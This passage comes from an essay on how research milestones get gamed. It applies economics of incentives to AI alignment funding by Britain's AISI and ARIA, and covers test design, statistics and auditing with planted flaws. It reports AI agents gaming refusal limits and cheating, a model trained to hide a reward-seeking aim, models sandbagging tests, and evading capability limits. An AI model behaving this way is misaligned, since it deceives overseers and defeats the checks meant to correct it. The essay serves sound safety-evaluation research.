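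A comparison of real scientists supports the same conclusion. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares biologists and medical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI tolerates early failure and lets its researchers change direction, while the NIH grants had short review cycles, results agreed in advance and little forgiveness for failure at renewal. *Make better science less limits longer time* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009), a blog post about an earlier version of the study, reports that the study tracked 73 scientists, whom HHMI had chosen from 1993 to 1995, until 2006.

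The researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists who resembled the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time. HHMI's scientists produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate and were more likely to move into new topics. But HHMI picked them because it expected them to do exceptional work, and weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could observe. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige, which may attract better students and more citations. The study is therefore decent evidence for HHMI's whole approach, but weaker evidence for tolerance of failure alone.

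Several of the eight cases fit this theory. DARPA's 1976 speech test gave no credit to a statistical method that would do better on later computers, and its yearly tests after 1986 gave teams a reason to drop unfamiliar methods. NavLab could start slowly because nobody expected it to be fast that year. The fixed-wage group resembles the outside researchers who had little reason to use the Autonomous Land Vehicle even after DARPA dropped its milestones.

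### Professional pride

Economic models of incentives tend to predict more gaming than the cases show. Carnegie Mellon published Hearsay-II's poor result on a harder grammar, BBN attempted a harder speech task than the target required, and Martin Marietta's engineers criticized their own program's schedule. The people involved cared about the research and about what their colleagues would think of it.

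Economists can include such motives. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*, assumed that professional soldiers do not shirk, so what matters is where they direct their effort. In their model, some commanders share the government's goal and ignore the metric, while others maximize the metric. A government that cannot tell which kind it has will think the war is going better than it is if its commander is maximizing the metric. A research funder who trusts its teams' professional standards runs the same risk.

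They also separate a metric's effect on behavior from the information it gives. In one of their examples, the commander always chooses the right kind of attack, but the metric reads the same whether the war is going very well or only fairly well. Anthropic's Petri audits of the small models were the reverse case, because they were informative but gave the agents no incentive.

Pride may even make strong rewards safer. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider a company that wants both profit and social impact but can measure profit better. They show that the company may do best to appoint a manager who cares too much about impact, because it can then pay strongly for profit without the manager neglecting impact. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), which is also about human managers, makes a similar argument and adds that larger rewards for the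 badly measured task would only increase gaming. By this reasoning, DARPA could have set demanding demonstrations more safely for a team obsessed with computer vision than for a contractor hired to integrate other people's work.

But a funding system can also weaken people's pride in their work. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) simulates a competition in which those who score badly on a proxy may drop out and be replaced by copies of the winners with slightly altered habits. Habits that raise the proxy can spread in this way even if nobody decides to game it. The system settles at a level of corruption that depends on how much of the goal the proxy captures and how strongly people want to do their job well. This is only a simulation, but Italy's habilitation carries the same danger, because a researcher who refuses to chase citations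 may never qualify to become a professor. Such selection has less time to work in a DARPA program lasting four or five years.

### Pressure on the funder

In most of these models, the principal wants the real goal and only has trouble measuring it. Government agencies also have to satisfy legislators, which can give them their own reason to want high scores on the measure.

A small change to Baker's model shows how this affects the size of the reward. Suppose the funder gains k in political credit for every unit of the measured result, in addition to the value of the work. The bonus it prefers is then:

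b = f·g/|g|² + k

In the example with the trick, the best bonus was 1/2. If k is also 1/2, the funder will choose a bonus of 1. The measured result doubles, which would look good in a budget hearing, but the surplus falls to zero. Unlike the funder in the earlier example, this one might know about the trick and pay for it anyway.

Political pressure also makes the economists' remedies harder to use. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed payment, a legislature has no results to inspect, and Manso's tolerance of early failure can look like waste. A program manager may not stay long enough to benefit from a patient approach. Blanken and Lepore recall an old comparison between American soldiers in the Second World War, who went home when the war was won, and those in Vietnam, who went home after a year whatever happened. DARPA's managers typically leave within five years, so their position is closer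 to that of the soldiers in Vietnam, although many care a great deal about their programs.

The same pressures may explain why agencies announce strict go/no-go decisions and then rarely stop anything. Announcing a strict rule reassures legislators, but canceling a project later means admitting a failure. If teams believe the threat, they may avoid risky methods, as participants did in the lemonade stand experiment. If the agency then keeps funding teams that fail, it doesn't save the money the threat was meant to save.

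## How alignment milestones could be made harder to game

Two British public bodies already use milestones in the AI safety research they fund. Neither has published enough for outsiders to judge the milestones, but their rules show which of the older programs' problems they have dealt with.

### What government funders do now

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and companies. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams receive funding monthly in arrears, "subject to submission of milestone-based reporting". Read literally, this requires a team to submit the report but not to reach the milestone, which is less strict than DARPA's template contract.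 At the end, the Alignment Project's own staff review the final report and decide whether the team has achieved everything it agreed to. AISI's *Grants* gives the same payment terms for the smaller Challenge Fund.

A research sponsor helps each shortlisted team improve its proposal. AISI keeps sponsors off the selection panel "to avoid advocacy bias" (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). After the award, the team typically has monthly calls with its sponsor and reports against agreed metrics. The application guidance does not bar the sponsor from the final review or provide for an independent test. AISI does not appear to have published any project's milestones.

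The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI program. The program began as an attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, and now mostly builds tools for proving that software is correct. That work is closer to computer security than to alignment, but ARIA has published much more than AISI about how it checks results.

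Under ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (February 2025), teams drafted their own quarterly milestones, and ARIA's staff then revised the milestones with them. A go/no-go decision followed after 12 months. ARIA planned to judge the teams that designed user interfaces by reviews from the other researchers who had to use those interfaces. This measure is close to the goal, as was DARPA's when naval officers tried out its planning system in Hawaii.

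A second call under the same title, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million in June 2025 to a single nonprofit for machine learning research. Applicants had to propose metrics, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how far each metric would improve, taking account of general progress in AI as well as their own work. This is a good way to avoid rewarding a team for progress it did not cause. If a score rises from 40 to 70, and ordinary progress would have taken it to 60, the team has contributed 10 points. ARIA canceled the award before choosing a recipient.

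ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million cybersecurity funding call from May 2026, sets out the program's most developed testing arrangement. Three to six "blue teams" write important software, such as the code that controls remote access to a network, and prove by computer that it has certain security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, building for the first six weeks while a separate "red team" is able to watch. The red team then spends a week trying to break the software and writes a report. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees on a new target with ARIA.

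ARIA wants the attacks because a proof shows only that software meets its written specification, and the people who wrote the specification may have left something out. So even a proof leaves a gap between the measure and the goal. ARIA planned to start the first projects in September 2026, but the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, does not yet name the winning teams or give results.

### A milestone that is easy to pass

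Neither funder's documents contain a milestone for alignment itself. Suppose a funder asked a team to "cut the rate of deceptive answers on a named benchmark from 10 percent to 1 percent". The team could meet this milestone without making any model more honest, even though it has a clear number and a legislator could understand it.

The team could train its model on the benchmark's questions, if they are public. It could teach the model to decline any question that might tempt it to lie, or switch to a newer model that already scores better. It could also get lucky. If the benchmark has 100 questions, a model that deceives 3 percent of the time has a 19 percent chance of giving no more than one deceptive answer. If the team tests five such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 66 percent, and researchers normally test many.

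### Agreeing on the test before the grant

DARPA's speech program of the 1970s ended in a dispute partly because nobody had settled the details of testing at the start. An alignment funder should therefore write the whole test procedure into the grant, including the model, the instructions it will receive, the number of attempts and who decides whether an answer is deceptive.

The procedure also has to deal with refusals. When Anthropic's AI agents had a limit on refusals, they went right up to it, so it would be safer to count every refusal of a reasonable question as a failure. However, this would penalize the team as much for an unhelpful answer as for a lie, which is the same problem as counting "the city of penalty" as one edit.

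Setting the test procedure before any research begins takes weeks of expert work, and the experts may choose badly. A trial run on an unmodified model would reveal some mistakes. If half of the "deceptive" answers turn out to be responses to confusing questions, the funder can fix the test before anyone's payment depends on it.

The grant should also state how difficult the test is. A model that never lies about the capital of France may still lie about whether it finished a task. If the milestone specifies only a percentage, whoever picks the questions decides whether the team passes. Carnegie Mellon's choice of grammar largely decided its result in 1976.

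Speech researchers eventually could use perplexity to measure a task's difficulty. Nobody has a comparable measure of how strongly a question elicits deception, but a funder can use other models to gauge a test's difficulty. Before the grant begins, it could run two or three unmodified models on the test and publish how often they deceive. If the same models deceive much less often on a later version, that version is easier, and the funder should tighten the target. This takes some computing time and works only while the reference models remain available. A question that is hard for them may also be easy for a different kind of model.

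### Who runs the test and what they see

Anthropic's experiments with AI agents had no neutral tester. A neutral tester would remove the temptation to choose a convenient benchmark or interpret a borderline answer generously. ARIA will not appoint the same organization to both its red and blue teams. It expects to spend £2 to £3 million of the £20 million budget, or 10 to 15 percent, on independent testing by the red team.

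Finding independent testers may be harder than paying for them. Few organizations can test advanced AI models well, and many of the people who can have worked for the companies that build them or have friends there. The funder might also want passing results, and a tester who hopes for another contract will know that. The funder should at least pay the tester the same amount whatever the result.

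The tester needs questions the team has never seen, as NIST had in DARPA's speech tests. Even secret questions lose value if the team keeps learning its score and adjusting the model. *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic's plan for catching misaligned models through many different checks, acknowledges that repeated use of the same tests creates "selection pressure that undermines those tests". It suggests that a developer with many excellent checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through.

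Each official attempt therefore needs a new set of questions, so three attempts at a 3,000-question test would take 9,000. An AI model could write them cheaply, but the questions would share that model's patterns, and a team could learn those patterns by generating practice questions with the same model. The funder can publish the categories of question but keep secret the proportion of questions in each. This is a mild form of the uncertain weights that economists have studied.

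The tester should also get the raw records, including the training data, the code, and the logs of versions the team abandoned. The tester can't tell from a final score whether a team trained on imitations of the test or tried 40 versions. Anthropic's monitors caught its agents cheating because they could read what the agents had done. Reading everything is expensive, and companies will worry about their secrets, as they do in DARPA's quantum program. ARIA requires its blue teams to publish their specifications and proofs, but lets them keep ownership of the software. An alignment funder could similarly publish the test questions and the model's answers after the final attempt, when secrecy no longer matters.

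### Changing the target, and failing

ARIA's blue teams choose a new target every eight weeks, so a team that starts in September 2026 and finishes in November 2027 could have seven or eight targets. ARIA has a good reason for this, since it expects AI to make harder proofs possible during the program. But ARPA-E's records show how hard it is to tell later whether a team changed its target because it had learned something or to excuse a lack of progress.

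The remedy is a public log of changes to milestones that gives the reason for each change and states whether the team already had a result that met the new target. Keeping the log costs almost nothing. It may make staff reluctant to approve sensible changes, because each one would look like a lowered standard, so the funder should also record changes that made a target harder.

The funder also has to decide what a team gets if its method does not work. Under AISI's terms, if a team cannot complete its project, the funders may end the grant or ask for a partial refund "unless valid reasons are provided". The terms do not specify whether a careful experiment with a disappointing result counts as completion. A team that is unsure about this will prefer a method it already knows, as people did in the lemonade stand experiment when poor early profits could end their session.

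A funder could promise the full final payment for a pass and 80 percent of it for a well-documented negative result. The tester would confirm that the team had carried out the planned experiments and that its records were complete enough for others to learn from the failure. A team would then gain little by disguising a failure. But the funder would be paying for unsuccessful work, and might attract teams that never expected to succeed. It would need to check applicants' plans more carefully and explain to legislators why it had paid for failure.

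With these changes, the milestone might read:

> By June 30, 2028, the team will deliver an improved version of Model A. An independent tester will ask it 3,000 new questions, following the procedure in the grant agreement. The unmodified Model A must answer between 8 and 12 percent of these questions deceptively. The improved version passes if it gives no more than 20 deceptive answers or unreasonable refusals. The team may make two attempts, each with new questions, and will give the tester all its training records. The funder will publish every change to this milestone and the reason for it. A complete account of an unsuccessful attempt earns 80 percent of the final payment.

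This is much harder to game, but someone still has to decide which answers are deceptive. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, a perfectly honest model will get about 30 failures in 3,000 questions and miss the target. People would have to check every flagged answer, and a sample of the others because the grader may have missed some lies.

### How many trials a claim needs

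The limit of 20 failures in 3,000 comes from statistics. The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. If a model deceives with probability p on each question, and the questions are independent, its chance of getting through n questions without a single deceptive answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

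(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on 300 test questions, the result supports a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 percent. With no failures on 3,000 questions, the supported bound drops to 0.1 percent. A test with some failures needs more questions to support the same claim.

| Deceptive answers | Questions needed to support 1% | Questions needed to support 0.1% |
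|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 20 | 2,900 | 29,000 |

The 300-question test would save a funder money, but a good team could easily fail it by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of giving 300 honest answers in a row. It has about a 92 percent chance of passing the longer test, which allows 20 failures. A team that expects to fail a fair test through bad luck has more reason to look for an unfair way to pass, so the extra questions are probably worth paying for.

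The questions also have to be independent. If the tester writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the model may behave the same way in all ten versions. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent trials rather than 300, and a result with no failures supports only an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate.

These bounds hold only for situations like those in the test. A clean result on 3,000 questions about office work is little evidence of how a model would behave when running a laboratory. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

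Even a valid bound may be too weak. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a model that has a million conversations a day would deceive someone in 1,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a deception. A milestone of this kind can therefore cover common, minor failures, but not a rare act that would be catastrophic if it happened once.

### Planted flaws

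In an auditing exercise, researchers plant a flaw in a model for others to find. The funder knows what the flaw is, so it can measure whether an auditing method would detect a problem if there were one. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect one.

Anthropic ran its first large exercise in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automatic scorers used in AI training would rate highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model would not admit to this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated it had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic called the conditions "relatively favorable". The sample was also tiny, and three successes out of four are consistent with a true success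 rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent.

Later exercises had less encouraging results. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent working alone on the same model had found the hidden aim in 13 percent of attempts, which rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. In a harder exercise that AISI reported later that year, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and the auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it also produced false alarms because it sometimes improved models that had not been underperforming.

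AISI's use of innocent models is worth copying. Without them, an auditor who reports a flaw in every model gets a perfect score.

The labor required is becoming less of an obstacle. In his exchange with critics of his proposal, Marks guessed that a second flawed model as good as Anthropic's first would take 1.5 to 3 person-months, far less than the first took. At that rate, ten would take 15 to 30 person-months. He also pointed out that human auditors can attempt each flaw only once, because they then know the answer, but researchers can run a fresh AI agent as often as necessary.

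The main objection, from Ryan Greenblatt, is still that planted flaws may not resemble the dangerous ones. He also doubted that results from AI auditors would carry over to people. A tool might help an AI agent a great deal by saving it effort that a person could have put in. A team paid to find planted flaws might also learn how researchers usually plant them, which would raise its score without making it better at finding real ones.

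Anthropic thinks that if researchers in these exercises build a misaligned model that passes every check, the checks are probably inadequate. But it considers a failed attempt only "indirect and contingent" evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in so many other ways.

This suggests using planted flaws to disqualify bad tests rather than to certify good models. Before accepting a tester's favorable verdict on a real model, a funder could require the tester to pick out the flawed models from a mixed set prepared by a third party. A tester who misses most of them should not decide milestone payments. Finding them all meets only a minimum standard, because the tester could still miss a flaw that nobody thought to plant.

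### Perplexity as a limit on capability

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits across the AI industry, with perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would be based only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

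A model with lower perplexity predicts unseen text better. Pachocki argued that perplexity had remained a reliable guide to capability while other tests went out of date within months. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures OpenAI published, on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models score below 0.8, the range where Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear.

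Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving a score.

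Kaplan's objection looks right. A company near the limit would want its model to seem less capable than it is, the reverse of the usual temptation. It could stop making the model better at predicting text just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at software or biology. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored only 0.08 apart, so a company could also hide a difference that large in ability if it could shift its score by 0.08 without changing the model.

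Perplexity also measures capability, not alignment. An honest model and a deceptive one could predict text equally well. A limit based on perplexity could at most determine when a developer has to show that its safeguards are adequate. Showing that would still involve all the difficulties of the deception milestone.

### Expert judgment instead of fixed milestones

ARIA's cancellation of an £18 million award is a good argument for letting experts decide. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, had seen every leading model of the previous year exceed his expectations. He concluded that many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalled telling colleagues that he would probably select nobody. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did,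 shortly before applications closed.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the money went to software tools instead. If ARIA had already signed a two-year contract with fixed milestones, it might have paid a team to reach targets that ordinary progress would have reached anyway. Canceling so early also cost little, although ARIA had already paid several teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

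Richard Ngo went further in defending judgment in his exchange with Marks. He argued that the best scientists can tell for themselves whether their research is good, and that learning to do this is the most important part of becoming one. He did not mind that newcomers to alignment disagree about what to work on, because the field is confusing, and he would rather they follow different ideas than agree on a metric. A funder who took this view would back capable people with varied approaches and leave them alone for a few years, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does with biologists.

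Ngo's approach suits early research, where nobody knows what to measure. It is much less suitable when a team claims that a particular model is safe to use, because the funder has to decide whether to believe them. It also depends on finding good judges. At first, the safety researchers who rated proposals for *TASTE* agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance.

Experts can also be pressured. Anthropic's plan for catching misaligned models calls for action if a warning sign convinces "well-informed experts" that the model is less aligned than they expected. But under the plan, their decisions have to take account of competition, and a thorough investigation makes more sense if rivals are not already taking much greater risks. The same evidence could therefore stop a model when competition is weak and let it through when competition is intense, whereas a change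 to a fixed threshold would at least be obvious.

A judgment is also harder for outsiders to check than a score. Dalrymple's reasons are public because ARIA chose to publish an interview with him, and AISI has no obvious equivalent for its staff's decisions about final reports. Before its experts see a team's result, a funder could ask them to write down their reasons and the probability that the team will pass. After 20 or 30 projects, the funder would know whose predictions to trust, but only about test results. Unlike battery experts, who eventually find out which batteries worked in cars, alignment experts may never learn whether a model that passed was actually aligned.
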